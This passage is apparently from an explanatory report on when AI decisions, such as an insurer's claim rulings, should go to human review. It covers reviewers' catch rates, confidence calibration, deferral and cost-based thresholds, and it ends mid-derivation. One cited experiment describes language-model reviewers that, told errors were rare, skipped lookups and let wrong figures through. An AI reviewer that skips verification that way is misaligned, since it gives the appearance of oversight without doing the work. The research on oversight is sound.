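Reviewers catch fewer wrong decisions when they read the score too high and overturn more correct ones when they read it too low. A moderate misreading adds only a few errors in total, but it changes how many there are of each kind. An examiner who perceives the score as 30% misses about 5 wrong decisions and overturns 19 correct ones, while one who perceives it as 60% misses 17 and overturns 7.

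The model assumes that both kinds of error are equally bad, that examiners weigh evidence well, and that they can learn something from the file that the AI's score doesn't reflect. The last two assumptions often don't hold for real reviewers.

### How many errors people catch

*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (Cohen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) measured something close to both rates. The researchers gave 80 people ten logic questions each from the LSAT, the American law school admission test, along with ChatGPT-5's answers, choosing the questions so that six of the ten answers were correct. Each group of 20 people saw different information beside the answer.

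| Shown with the AI's answer | Wrong AI answers corrected | Correct AI answers rejected | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing else | 27.5% | 37.5% | 48.5% |
| Probability of each option | 35.0% | 45.0% | 47.0% |
| Explanation by an expert | 36.2% | 31.7% | 55.5% |
| Explanation by the AI | 47.5% | 10.8% | 72.5% |

Three of the four groups did worse than the AI's 60%, mainly because they rejected so many of its correct answers. The group that saw probabilities caught more errors than the group that saw only the answer, but also rejected more correct answers.

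The AI's explanations did not help in the same way on a set of visual puzzles. People who saw explanations corrected 16% of the AI's wrong answers, while people who saw probabilities corrected 38%. With 20 people per group, this difference could be due to chance. People working without AI solved only a quarter of the puzzles. A reviewer who suspects an error still has to find the right answer, which is harder with several options than with a yes-or-no claim.

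Catch rates are also low on tasks other than puzzles. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) cites a study in which physicians reviewed patient messages drafted by AI and caught between a quarter and a third of the errors planted by researchers. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people supervised AI agents on tasks that sometimes contained a defect with no obvious symptoms. They resolved 28% of these defects in the first round and 51% in the second. People who said they often used such agents did no better than the rest.

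People who see an AI's suggestions can catch fewer of its errors even when their overall accuracy barely changes. Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, collected judgements from 416 people on 3,957 questions, such as whether an AI agent's plan was unsafe. The most common answer among three people was right on 62.5% of the questions when they had no help, and on 61.7% when they saw a list of three answers suggested by an AI. On the questions the AI got wrong, however, accuracy fell from 36.7% to 20.6%, while it rose on the questions the AI got right. The comparison was not randomised, so differences between the groups of raters may explain part of the drop.

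### Confident wrong answers and hesitant right ones

In *Too Sure for Our Own Good*, Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues (2026) tested how confidence labels affect these choices. They gave 184 people 20 logic puzzles with five possible answers each. Participants answered each puzzle alone, then saw an AI's answer labelled high, medium or low confidence, and could change their own. The "AI" was a script that gave the right answer to ten of the 20 puzzles (50%). People in a pilot study had solved about 26% on their own, so the advice was worth considering.

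The researchers called the AI's confidence "calibrated" on the eight puzzles where the AI was right with high confidence or wrong with low confidence, and "miscalibrated" on the seven where it was wrong with high confidence or right with low confidence. The other five had medium confidence labels. Between their first and final answers, participants gained 20 percentage points in accuracy on the "calibrated" puzzles and 2 points on the "miscalibrated" ones.

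Their measure of over-reliance covers people who answered correctly at first and then saw wrong advice, and compares the odds of giving up the right answer with the odds of keeping it. Their measure of under-reliance covers people who were wrong at first and then saw correct advice, and compares the odds of rejecting the advice with the odds of taking it. On both measures, a value above 1 means the harmful response was more common.

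| Puzzles | Over-reliance | Under-reliance |
|---|---|---|
| "Calibrated" | 0.14 | 0.54 |
| "Miscalibrated" | 0.46 | 6.29 |
| High confidence | 0.46 | 0.53 |
| Medium confidence | 0.07 | 1.44 |
| Low confidence | 0.14 | 5.96 |

Most people who had the right answer kept it, even when they received confident wrong advice. But people who had a wrong answer usually rejected correct advice labeled "low confidence".

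The names "calibrated" and "miscalibrated" are misleading. Calibration can be judged only over many answers, so one confident wrong answer doesn't show that calibration is poor. Fregosi and colleagues instead sorted single answers by whether the label matched the answer's correctness, which mixes calibration with discrimination. The label separated right answers from wrong ones perfectly on the "calibrated" puzzles and was reversed on the "miscalibrated" ones.

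All participants saw the same AI, so the experiment did not compare a well-calibrated AI with a badly calibrated one. The AI's confidence labels were high for correct advice or low for wrong advice 8 times out of 15, about what a coin toss would achieve. In the table, the "miscalibrated" and high-confidence rows have the same over-reliance figure because all the wrong advice on "miscalibrated" puzzles had a high-confidence label. The results are good evidence that people follow confidence labels. They don't show that an insurer would gain 20 points by calibrating its scores, because even with perfect calibration some low-scoring decisions turn out to be right. The two sets also contained different puzzles, so their difficulty may have affected the gains.

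In *Beyond Accuracy*, Li and Steyvers (2025) separate the two properties and calculate how much discrimination helps an ideal decision-maker who knows what each score means. By their formula, a person who is right 70% of the time on every case would reach about 80% with an AI that is right 80% of the time but has an AUROC of only 0.60. The same person would reach about 85% with an AI that is right 75% of the time but has an AUROC of 0.90, because they can tell when to ignore it. In an experiment with 110 people, participants also made better decisions when the AI's confidence discriminated better.

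### Scores that run too high or too low

*Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2024) comes closer to testing calibration. In the study, 126 people said which of three cities a photograph showed, first alone and then with an AI's suggestion and its confidence as a percentage. The AI was right 70% of the time in every group, but its average confidence was 60%, 70% or 80%, depending on the group.

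| AI's average confidence | Advice adopted | Gain in accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 60% (underconfident) | 40% | 6.5 points |
| 70% (matches accuracy) | 57% | 11.9 points |
| 80% (overconfident) | 70% | 7.2 points |

The group with the overconfident AI followed wrong advice more often than the group with the well-calibrated one, and the group with the underconfident AI rejected correct advice more often. This fits the pattern in the model. With a ten-point error in either direction, participants lost nearly half of the benefit they could have had from the AI. Only 26% of people with the overconfident AI and 29% of those with the underconfident one noticed the problem.

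In a second experiment, another 126 people were told whether the AI was overconfident or underconfident and got feedback during practice. About three-quarters now recognised the problem. People with the overconfident AI followed less wrong advice, but they also rejected more correct advice, and their final results did not improve significantly. They had lost trust in the AI's answers as well as its percentages, although it was still right 70% of the time. Examiners who are told that the scores are too high might start changing decisions they should approve.

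Showing a bad score can be worse than showing none. In *How Displaying AI Confidence Affects Reliance and Hybrid Human-AI Performance*, Tejeda Lemus, Kumar and Steyvers (2023) had 135 people identify objects in distorted images with help from one of three AI classifiers. Seeing the best classifier's confidence raised the odds of a correct final answer by 14%. Seeing the worst classifier's confidence lowered the odds by 23%, and people switched to the AI's answer more often. The worst classifier also had the largest calibration error, so the experiment can't separate the effect of poor scores from that of poor answers.

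### Whether the reviewer checks

Reviewers catch many errors by looking something up, such as an exclusion in the policy, and a score can affect whether they do. Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026), in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, studied this with 192 people who did not work in medicine. Each person saw a language model's answers to eight hard medical questions and decided whether each answer was right. Half of the answers were wrong. Participants could open the links in an answer or search the web before deciding.

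One group saw no measure of uncertainty. The other groups saw a percentage for the whole answer, a percentage for each reasoning step, or red shading on individual words where the model's confidence was lower.

| Uncertainty shown for | Agreed with the AI | Opened a link | Searched the web |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67% | 56% | 34% |
| The whole answer | 66% | no significant change | no significant change |
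| Each reasoning step | 67% | 32% | 25% |
| Individual words | 73% | no significant change | no significant change |

People who saw a percentage for each step did much less checking, perhaps because a diagram of supporting and opposing arguments felt like a check in itself. Their confidence in their own answers also fell, so feeling sure does not explain why they checked less. Shading on individual words made people agree with the AI more often. In every group, people accepted more than half of the AI's wrong answers, and none of the displays significantly changed final accuracy.

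These participants were not experts, and the model's uncertainty estimates differed in how they were produced as well as how they were displayed. The step-by-step percentages might have worked better if they had been more accurate. Still, the results are a reason not to judge a score only by how well reviewers seem to engage with it. For example, an examiner could spend five minutes studying a detailed confidence breakdown without ever opening the policy.

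### Reviewers in real jobs

In 2016, Allegheny County in Pennsylvania gave its child-welfare hotline workers a tool that scores the risk to children in each reported family from 1 to 20. The workers decide whether to investigate a report. If the tool scored the risk that a child would be removed from home at 18 or more, they needed a supervisor's approval not to investigate. The county later found that a technical fault had fed the tool wrong data, so some of the scores the workers saw had been too high or too low.

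*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) recalculated the scores for 11,802 reports from before and after the tool's introduction and compared them with the workers' decisions. The workers did use the tool, investigating 71% of the reports in the highest-risk group after it was introduced, up from 58% before.

But they did not rely on it alone. Among reports with a displayed score between 11 and 15, they investigated almost 60% of those whose score should have been higher and about 30% of the others. They were as likely to investigate a highest-risk report when its displayed score was more than 12 points too low as when it was right. Their judgement seems to have been sound, since more than half of the investigated families in that underestimated group went on to receive services, compared with 15% of the other investigated families with similar displayed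 scores.

Reviewers were worse at spotting scores that were too high. They investigated 66% of all reports that the screen marked as needing approval to close, and 57% of those it marked that way by mistake. For lower scores, overestimates made little visible difference to their decisions.

These percentages are based on a comparison with the score the tool should have given, which can also be wrong about a family, so they are not catch rates. The tool also predicted a future event, not whether an answer was correct. But the decisions were real, and the study shows that experienced staff can overrule an incorrect score.

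De-Arteaga and colleagues offer several reasons why the hotline workers managed it. The workers had heard the call, could look up the correct records in the county's database, and had learned to make these decisions before the tool existed. Most laboratory participants lacked these advantages. An examiner with the full claim file and years of experience is closer to the hotline workers, while a new recruit who sees only the AI's summary is closer to a laboratory participant doing logic puzzles. The county's errors may also have been easy to spot, because the fault often made a family's recorded history disappear.

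#### Doctors and judges

Wrong advice can mislead even experienced professionals. *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction* (Bondi, Koster and colleagues, 2021) describes an experiment from the same year in which clinicians made worse diagnoses when they received incorrect advice. Radiologists in the experiment rated advice labelled as coming from an AI lower in quality than advice labelled as human, although people had written all of it. Reviewers with a low opinion of AI in general may therefore still miss its mistakes.

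Neely (2026), in *A human in the loop is not a control*, reports on a randomised study of 48 physicians who classified heart sounds with an AI. The researchers lowered the AI's reliability in steps from 90% to zero, and the physicians' accuracy fell from about 81% to about 58%. The AI was wrong about every recording in the last block, so the physicians caught about 58% of its errors there. Only 12.5% volunteered that the AI had got worse, and 37.5% said so when asked. Forming an opinion before seeing the AI's answer did not help. In the last block, physicians who did this were right 52% of the time, compared with 65% for those who saw the answer first. More than a third of the participants were still in training, and few real systems fail so completely.

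Judges seem to correct errors selectively. De-Arteaga and colleagues summarise a study of sentencing in Maryland, where people had miscalculated some of the recommended sentences. For violent offences, judges were more likely to follow recommendations that were mistakenly lenient, and they tended to discount those that were mistakenly severe. Studies of pretrial risk scores found that judges differed widely in how often they followed the scores. In Kentucky, judges overrode low and moderate scores more often for Black defendants than for white ones. An insurer should therefore measure separately how often its examiners catch wrong refusals and wrong payments, and compare both rates across groups of customers.

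### What reviewers infer from the escalation

When a claim reaches the review queue, the examiner can already tell that the AI was not confident about it. The score already reflects that doubt. If the screen shows 60% and the examiner lowers it further because "the system flagged this one", they count the same doubt twice and will change too many correct decisions.

Bondi and colleagues tested what reviewers do when they know an AI has passed a case to them. Their AI classified photographs from wildlife cameras in the Serengeti by whether they contained an animal, and deferred uncertain cases to people. They showed 198 people 80 deferred photographs, half of which the AI had classified correctly. With each photograph, participants saw that the AI had deferred, what it had predicted, both or neither.

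Participants were right 58.4% of the time when they were shown neither the AI's prediction nor a message that it had deferred, and 61.9% when they were told only that it had deferred. Perhaps they expected a difficult photograph and looked harder. Seeing the prediction lowered average accuracy from 60.2% to 57.8%, even though the AI was right half the time.

This happened because the same photographs were hard for both people and the AI. Seeing the AI's prediction when it was right added only 5 points to people's accuracy, since most would have agreed with it anyway. When it was wrong, people were close to guessing and easier to sway, and seeing the prediction lowered their accuracy by nearly 9 points. Claims that are hard for the AI may well be hard for the examiner too. If so, showing the examiner the AI's "not covered" would do the most damage on the claims where an independent view is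 most needed.

An insurer should measure catch rates on escalated cases, because an examiner's accuracy on ordinary claims is likely to be a poor guide to their accuracy on escalated ones. In the photograph study, volunteers who had labelled the whole collection were right about 96% of the time, but the participants barely beat chance on the deferred photographs. The two figures are not strictly comparable, because the volunteers and participants were different people and the researchers had chosen the 80 photographs to balance the AI's right and wrong answers.

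#### When silence looks like an answer

Clinicians responded differently to a similar message. In *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025) gave 259 hospital clinicians cases of acute breathing failure, which can come from pneumonia, heart failure, chronic lung disease or a combination. An AI scored each condition. For one group, the software hid the scores that were likely to mislead and displayed "the model defers to you" instead.

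| On conditions where the AI was mostly wrong | Correct treatment decisions | Needed treatments missed | Unneeded treatments given |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 62% | 31% | 40% |
| AI's score shown | 50% | 41% | 55% |
| AI's score hidden, with a message | 55% | 42% | 41% |

Hiding the wrong scores stopped the clinicians from giving extra unneeded treatments. But they still missed more needed treatments than without an AI, and about as many as when they saw the wrong scores. All of them had confirmed beforehand that a deferral was not an opinion about the patient. Some may still have taken a missing pneumonia score as a sign that the patient didn't have pneumonia, especially when the screen showed a score for heart failure.

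Missed treatments rose by 13 percentage points among clinicians who had never used such a tool in practice and by 2 points among those who had. Jabbour and colleagues treat this comparison as exploratory because the experienced group also included more physicians and more older people.

The two experiments are compatible because the AI in the wildlife study deferred on the only question asked, while in the hospital cases it answered some questions and left others blank. A claims system that answers questions about the excess, the date and the cause of damage but defers on an exclusion could lead an examiner to think the exclusion doesn't apply.

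### Rare errors, long shifts and false alarms

The insurer's examiners find errors in 38% of escalated claims. If they reviewed only the decisions marked 93%, they would find errors in 7%. The signal detection model predicts that this lower error rate alone would cut the share of errors they catch from about 67% to 16%, even with the same skill and care. When errors are rare, suspicious evidence is more often a false lead, so an examiner who wants to make as few mistakes as possible needs stronger evidence before changing a decision. An employer who considers a missed error much worse than a wrong change would want examiners to act on weaker evidence.

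People's attention also suffers when targets are rare. When searching images, they miss rare targets more often than common ones, which psychologists call the low-prevalence effect. Reduced effort may be part of the cause. In one experiment in *Counting the Bandages* (2026), reviewers checked drafts with a real error rate of 30%. When told the rate was 3%, they looked nothing up in 29 of 40 reviews, and wrong figures got through in 22.5% of the drafts. When told the true rate, they looked something up in all 40 reviews, and no wrong figures got through. Every reviewer who looked up a line that exposed the error corrected it.

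Those reviewers appear to have been language models, so the figures may not carry over to people. But managers will recognize the pattern of reviewers who stop opening files because they expect no errors. Confidence scores that are consistently too high create that expectation. Penny Crosman reports in *Another potential AI problem* (2026) that bank leaders have begun to worry about staff who stop noticing the mistakes of an AI that is usually right.

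Evidence on long shifts is thinner. Hembree (2026), in *Amazon Says Human-in-the-Loop AI Fails*, quotes a senior Amazon security engineer who thinks human review breaks down under repetition. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, cite overseers' own accounts of struggling to stay engaged, and argue that long use of automation also weakens the skills needed for oversight. These are reasons to expect the catch rate to fall over a day or a year, but they don't show how much. Over a short session, practice can outweigh fatigue, as may have happened in *Looks Fine to Me*, where people resolved more defects in the second round.

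The effect of time pressure is better documented. Research reviewed by De-Arteaga and colleagues suggests that people rely too much on decision aids when they are rushed or the task is complex, and that this over-reliance is weaker when they must answer to others for the outcome. An hourly claims quota may therefore lower insurance examiners' catch rate more than misreading the score does.

Frequent false alarms could push in the same direction. Of the insurer's 300 escalations, 185 are false alarms, partly because a 90% threshold is meant to escalate even decisions that are more likely right than wrong. An examiner who keeps approving flagged claims may stop treating a flag as a reason to look closely. None of the experiments above varied the share of false alarms, so the size of this effect on AI review is uncertain.

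An underconfident score produces many more false alarms. Burleigh's threshold escalated 47% of GPT-5.4 nano's judgements, but only about 12% of all the model's judgements were wrong, so about three-quarters or more of the escalated cases were false alarms.

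## How an escalation threshold is calculated from costs

An insurer can calculate its escalation threshold from the cost of a wrong decision, the cost of a review and the accuracy of the reviewers, rather than choosing 90% because it is a round number.

### The basic rule

Let *r* be the chance that the AI's decision is wrong, *C* the cost of a wrong decision, *h* the cost of a review and *a* the chance that the reviewer decides correctly. If the AI's decision goes out without review, the insurer's expected cost is *rC*. If an examiner reviews it, the insurer pays *h* whatever happens, and it still bears the cost *C* if the examiner gets the claim wrong, which has a probability of 1 − *a*. A review is therefore worthwhile when

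$$rC > h + (1-a)C$$

Dividing both sides by *C* gives the escalation threshold:

$$r > \frac{h}{C} + (1-a)$$

Suppose a review costs $20 and a wrong decision costs $1,000, counting complaints, corrections and the harm to the customer. With the cost of one review as the unit, *h* is 1 and *C* is 50. If the examiner is always right, the threshold is 1/50, so any decision with more than a 2% risk of error should go to review. If the examiner is right 95% of the time, the threshold rises to 2% + 5% = 7%, or a confidence of 93%. The refusal of the burst-pipe claim is then exactly at the threshold, so reviewing it costs the same on average as not reviewing it.

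The table applies the 95%-accurate examiner to the insurer's 1,000 past decisions, with costs measured in reviews.

| Stated confidence | Decisions | Share wrong | Cost without review | Cost with review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 100 | 55% | 2,750 | 350 |
| 80% | 200 | 30% | 3,000 | 700 |
| 93% | 400 | 7% | 1,400 | 1,400 |
| 99% | 300 | 3% | 450 | 1,050 |

Escalating every claim marked below 90% costs 2,900 in total, compared with 7,600 for no review and 3,500 for reviewing every claim. Full review costs more than the 90% threshold partly because the examiner would make about 15 errors on the 300 decisions marked 99%, while the AI made only 9.

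The threshold can never be lower than the examiner's error rate, however cheap reviews are. If the insurer decides that a wrong decision costs $2,000 instead of $1,000, the threshold falls only from 7% to 6%. This helps because the cost of wrongly refusing a family's claim is hard to estimate, whereas the insurer can measure its examiners' accuracy. An examiner who gets 83 of the 300 escalated claims wrong, as in the earlier example, has an error rate of 28%, which raises the threshold to about 30%. The decisions marked 80% are then barely worth reviewing.

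The rule treats the examiner as equally accurate on every claim. This is a simplification, since *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2026) found that people put in less effort when they saw confident AI predictions.

Applying the rule also requires knowing the true risk of error, which is hard to establish when the threshold is low. With a perfect examiner and a 2% threshold, an insurer that took the scores at face value would send out decisions marked 99% without review. In its records, 9 of those 300 decisions were wrong, or 3%. That rate would justify reviewing them all, but its margin of error is about two percentage points, so the insurer can't be sure the true rate is above 2%.

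### Reading machines, medical tests and learning to defer

C. K. Chow worked on this problem in the 1950s for machines that read printed characters, which are sometimes too smudged to identify. Chow (1957), in *An optimum character recognition system using decision functions*, assigned a cost to each consequence of the machine's decisions and looked for the system with the lowest expected cost. Chow's later paper, *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970), gave the best rule for when a machine should "reject" a case, meaning decline to answer it. For a yes-or-no question where *p* is the probability of "yes", the rule is:

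- answer "yes" if *p* is above 1 − *c*
- answer "no" if *p* is below *c*
- reject the case if *p* is between *c* and 1 − *c*.

Here *c* is the cost of a rejection as a fraction of the cost of an error, which is the same as *h*/*C*. The rule is the same as the basic rule with a perfect reviewer. If there are two possible answers and *c* is more than 0.5, the machine should never reject anything, because the more probable answer has at most a 50% risk of being wrong.

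*Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out that the rule does not need an exact probability. If *c* is 0.2, it only matters whether *p* is above 0.8, not whether it is 0.88 or 0.96. An insurer that uses scores only for routing can therefore tolerate an inaccurate score, as long as it falls on the correct side of the threshold.

Chow also showed how to calculate the error rate from how the number of rejected cases changes with the threshold. Suppose the insurer lowers its confidence threshold from 94% to 92% and 400 claims leave the review queue. Those claims have scores between 92% and 94%, so each has about a 7% chance of being decided wrongly, and about 28 more wrong decisions will go out. The calculation works only if the scores are calibrated.

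Doctors face a similar choice about whether to order a test. Stephen Pauker and Jerome Kassirer's *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980) derived two thresholds for the probability that a patient has a disease. The doctor should neither test nor treat below the "testing" threshold, and should treat without testing above the "test-treatment" threshold. A test is worthwhile only between the two, where its result can change what the doctor does. For example, a test is pointless if the patient would have a 98% chance of heart disease after an abnormal result and a 76% chance after a normal one, and the doctor would treat at either level.

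Mungan's *The Undertesting Bias in Clinical Decision Making* objects that these thresholds treat a test as either positive or negative, with fixed accuracy. Many tests give a graded result, so a doctor can choose a cut-off to suit the patient, and ignoring this leads to too little testing. Using a fixed value for *a* could similarly understate the benefit of an examiner who asks for stronger evidence on some claims than on others.

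Reviewers also differ in which cases they are good at. In *Predict Responsibly*, Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017) introduced "learning to defer", in which an AI uses both its own record and the reviewer's to learn when to hand over a case. They proved that the reject option is equivalent to learning to defer when the reviewer's expected loss is the same on every case. In their example, an AI is bad at detecting melanomas without pigment, but the doctor is even worse. A rule based on the AI's confidence would still send those patients to the doctor.

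Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, showed that if all errors cost the same and review costs nothing, the AI should hand a case to the expert when the expert is at least as likely as the AI to be right. This is the basic rule with *h* set to zero and a different *a* for each case.

They also recommend training the AI and the escalation rule together. Suppose examiners decide storm claims perfectly but struggle with theft. A simple AI model should then specialise in theft, but if the insurer trains it without considering the examiners, it will be fitted to both kinds of claim and may handle neither well. But joint training requires access to the model and past examples of the examiners' decisions. An insurer that buys a finished AI product can usually only adjust the rule around it.

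### When one kind of error costs more

Wrongly refusing a claim rarely costs the same as wrongly paying one. In *Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift*, Yu, Liu and Zhang (2026) studied unequal costs with an AI that uses weather and river-flow data to estimate whether the Columbia River is warmer than 18°C on a given day. Water that warm can harm salmon. Yu and colleagues set the cost of missing a warm day at 100, a false alarm at 3 and an expert review at 1. They chose these figures for illustration and did not measure them.

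If the reviewer is always right, the threshold depends on the AI's answer. If the AI says "safe", a mistake would be a missed warm day, so the threshold is a 1/100, or 1%, chance of error. If it says "too warm", a mistake would be a false alarm, so the threshold is 1/3, or about 33%. Similarly, if an insurer estimates that a wrong refusal costs as much as 100 reviews and a wrong payment as much as 10, it would review refusals below 99% confidence and payments below 90%.

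An imperfect reviewer can make either mistake. If *p* is the probability that the water is too warm, the rule becomes

$$r\,C_{\text{answer}} > h + (1-a)\left[p\,C_{\text{miss}} + (1-p)\,C_{\text{false alarm}}\right]$$

where *C*<sub>answer</sub> is the cost if the answer the AI gave is wrong. When both errors cost the same, this reduces to the basic rule.

If a reviewer is right 95% of the time, the two thresholds rise by very different amounts, so adding five points to both would be a mistake. The threshold for "safe" rises only from 1% to 1.2%, while the threshold for "too warm" rises from 33% to 76%. If the AI gives the more probable answer, its risk of being wrong never exceeds 50%, so nobody should review its "too warm" warnings. For example, leaving alone a warning with a 40% chance of being wrong costs 0.4 × 3 = 1.2 on average. Reviewing it costs about 4.1 on average, because there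 is a small chance that the reviewer will make the very expensive mistake of cancelling the warning when the water really is too warm.

#### A simple rule against a richer one

Yu and colleagues compared two ways of choosing which days to escalate. Chow's rule used only the AI's probability. A risk model combined confidence with other signals, such as disagreement between models and how unusual the day's data were. They tested both on 1,208 days from 2015 onwards, assuming a perfect reviewer.

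| Policy | Days reviewed | Average cost per day |
|---|---|---|
| No review, "too warm" if above 50% | 0% | about 2.6 |
| No review, cut-off adjusted for costs | 0% | 0.60 |
| Richer risk model | 44% | 0.57 |
| Chow's confidence rule | 31% | 0.42 |

The richer model was slightly better than confidence alone at separating right answers from wrong ones (AUROC 0.889 versus 0.869), but it escalated more days and still let through slightly more costly errors. This was probably because the 1% threshold required it to identify very small risks after learning from only about 100 errors.

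Most of the saving came from changing the AI's cut-off, which required no reviewers. An insurer should therefore check whether the cut-off suits the costs involved before paying people to review the AI's answers.

On 12 other prediction models, Chow's rule was cheaper for six and the richer approach was cheaper for the other six. On a model deliberately made overconfident, the richer approach cost 0.57 a day and Chow's rule cost 1.48. Recalibrating the confidence scores alone did about as well as using the full set of signals, so an insurer with unreliable scores could try this before building a more complicated risk model.

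#### How accurate the reviewer has to be

Escalation raises accuracy only if the reviewer is right more often than the AI on the escalated cases. The AI was right on 93.05% of the days that the richer model escalated. In simulations, a reviewer with 90% accuracy lowered overall accuracy from 92.7% to 91.3%, and one with 95% accuracy raised it to 93.6%.

The AI was about as accurate on the escalated days as on all days because, with these costs, the rule escalates answers based more on how expensive an error would be than on how likely it is. It therefore escalates many "safe" answers that are almost certainly right.

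Review can therefore save money while increasing the number of wrong decisions. With a reviewer who was right only 70% of the time, overall accuracy fell to 84%, but the average cost was 1.56, compared with 2.6 for no review with the usual cut-off. Adjusting the cut-off without using a reviewer would have cost even less, at 0.60.

### Unfamiliar rivers

Yu and colleagues then tried the AI at ten other river stations, where it was wrong on between 34% and 83% of days. The AI's confidence stayed high even at stations where its predictions were often wrong, so Chow's rule escalated at most 36% of days at any station and was never the lowest-cost policy.

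The richer system had a safeguard that compared each day's data with the training data. If the two differed too much, it set the estimated risk of error to at least 50%. The safeguard flagged every day at all ten stations, so an expert reviewed everything. With a perfect reviewer and no limit on reviews, reviewing everything had the lowest cost at eight of the ten stations.

The safeguard detected that the task was beyond the AI's ability, but the system still couldn't identify which answers were wrong. When the researchers fixed the share of days for review at half and used a 95%-accurate reviewer, the richer system cost 1.77 a day, compared with 1.78 for Chow's rule and 1.87 for no review, so reviewing half the days saved about 5%. An insurer that starts covering a new type of property might also need to review every claim until it has enough outcomes to check the scores.

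*The Confidence Gate Theorem* (Doku, 2026) gives a condition that the insurer can check. Raising the threshold never lowers the accuracy of the remaining automatic decisions if and only if no band of scores is more accurate than all the scores above it combined. The insurer's past decisions meet this condition, since accuracy rises with every step up in the score. But this can change over time. When Doku tested film-rating predictions on later data, a confidence measure based on the number of past ratings violated the condition as often as a random one did. Even a large number of old ratings can reflect tastes that people no longer have.

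*Uncertainty-Aware Systems for Human-AI Collaboration* (Pearson et al., 2026) recommends switching between escalation policies as uncertainty changes, an approach that outperformed existing methods in fraud detection.

### When there are too few reviewers

The cost rule may escalate more cases than the staff can review. Yu and colleagues prove that the best use of limited reviews is to rank cases by expected saving, which is the expected cost of accepting the AI's answer without review minus the expected cost of a review. Reviewers start at the top and stop when they run out of time or the saving reaches zero.

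This order can differ from a ranking by confidence. Suppose a wrong refusal costs 100 times as much as a review, a wrong payment costs 10 times as much, and the examiner is always right. Reviewing a refusal with a 5% risk of error saves, on average, 5 − 1 = 4 times the cost of a review, while reviewing a payment with a 30% risk saves 3 − 1 = 2 times that cost. The examiner should read the refusal first, although the AI is much more confident about it.

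*A Framework for Optimizing Human-Machine Interaction in Classification Systems* (Muric and Minton, 2026) shows that if all errors cost the same and reviewers are perfect, they should first review the yes-or-no cases with probabilities closest to 50%. Each further review is then worth less than the one before. At the insurer, the first 100 reviews would include 55 wrong decisions, the next 200 would include 60, the next 400 would include 28, and the last 300 would include only 9.

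Ranking cases by risk and cost ignores whether the reviewer knows anything that could change the decision. Shah, Mandal and Azhar (2026), in *Residual Expertise Is Not Decision Value*, estimated this for an AI that reads chest X-rays, using five radiologists' opinions on 500 images. When all errors cost the same, reviewing 20% of cases raised accuracy by 16.4 percentage points if the system chose them by the expected value of the radiologist's opinion, 14.4 points if it chose those closest to the threshold, and 7.6 points if it chose at random. The gains were this large because the AI made many errors.

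The advantage disappeared when false alarms were treated as five times as bad as missed diagnoses. The AI then reported a condition only when its probability was above 83%, and radiologists' opinions rarely moved a case across that threshold. Even in the 10% of cases where a radiologist disagreed most with the AI, 97% of reviews would not have changed the decision. An insurer could waste reviews in the same way on claims where examiners know a lot but can't get the evidence needed to change the outcome.

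#### Queues

Sending a case to a reviewer can also delay later cases. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues, 2026) adds this delay to the cost of a review. In one of its set-ups, an error cost 1, a review cost 0.25 and each waiting case cost 0.03 per round. The experts were always right and had a 35% chance of finishing a case in each round. Without the waiting cost, the system should escalate any answer with more than a 25% risk of error. With it, the threshold is at least 31% even when no cases are waiting, and it rises as the queue grows. An insurer using this method could therefore treat two identical claims differently depending on the length of the queue, which it might find hard to justify to its customers.

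The system also has to learn how accurate answers are at each confidence level, and it gets the right answer only for cases that an expert has reviewed. If it overestimates the accuracy of answers marked 80%, it stops escalating them and so gets no more reviews that could correct the estimate. Saketos and colleagues avoid this by using a cautious estimate of accuracy until enough reviews have come back. On a set of medical questions, a rule that treated the scores as accurate had 20 to 65 times as much avoidable cost as their best method.

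### Errors that no confidence threshold catches

Any confidence threshold misses wrong decisions that score above it. At the insurer, a 90% threshold lets through 37 wrong decisions, including 9 scored at 99%. To catch those 9, the insurer would have to escalate every decision in the sample.

Sometimes wrong answers get the highest possible confidence score. Saketos and colleagues measured the confidence of two small language models by how well 20 sampled answers to each medical question agreed. When all 20 agreed, which was the highest possible score, one model was right 79% of the time and the other 68%. No threshold could separate the correct unanimous answers from the wrong ones.

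This problem may not show up in the usual performance measures. *Deference-Aware Evaluation for Human-in-the-Loop AI Systems*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, tested how well six leading models chose which of 2,729 studies belonged in reviews of research evidence. The model that found the largest share of relevant studies was among the weakest once confident errors counted against it. It reached that share by confidently including studies that did not belong, and it passed almost no studies to a person. The best-calibrated model made the fewest confident errors, and the ranking stayed the same across the full range of confidence thresholds.

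That evaluation credits a model for passing difficult cases to a person and counts only confident wrong answers as failures. This is useful for choosing a model, but it isn't enough to decide how many cases to escalate, because reviews cost money and reviewers make mistakes.

The insurer can look for high-confidence errors by reviewing a random sample of the decisions that would otherwise go out automatically. If it checked 50 of the 700 decisions above the threshold, it would expect to find two or three wrong ones. An examiner with 95% accuracy would make about as many mistakes on those 50, so the corrections alone would not justify the review. But the insurer would also learn how often its high-confidence decisions are wrong, and it could have a second examiner check any disagreement with the AI before changing a decision.

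## How people's understanding changes the right threshold

The basic cost rule uses a single number for the reviewer, the chance of deciding a case correctly. But reviewers who trust a score too much catch fewer of the AI's errors, and those who trust it too little overturn more of its correct decisions. These changes move the threshold by different amounts, so the rule should include both the catch rate and the false-overturn rate.

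### Catch rate and false-overturn rate in the cost rule

Let *d* be the examiner's catch rate and *f* the false-overturn rate. As before, *r* is the chance that the AI's decision is wrong, *C* is the cost of a wrong decision, and *h* is the cost of a review.

Without a review, the insurer's expected cost is *rC*. With one, it pays *h* and can still end up with a wrong decision in two ways. The AI may be wrong and the examiner may miss it, which has a probability of *r*(1 − *d*). Or the AI may be right and the examiner may change its decision, which has a probability of (1 − *r*)*f*. A review is worthwhile when

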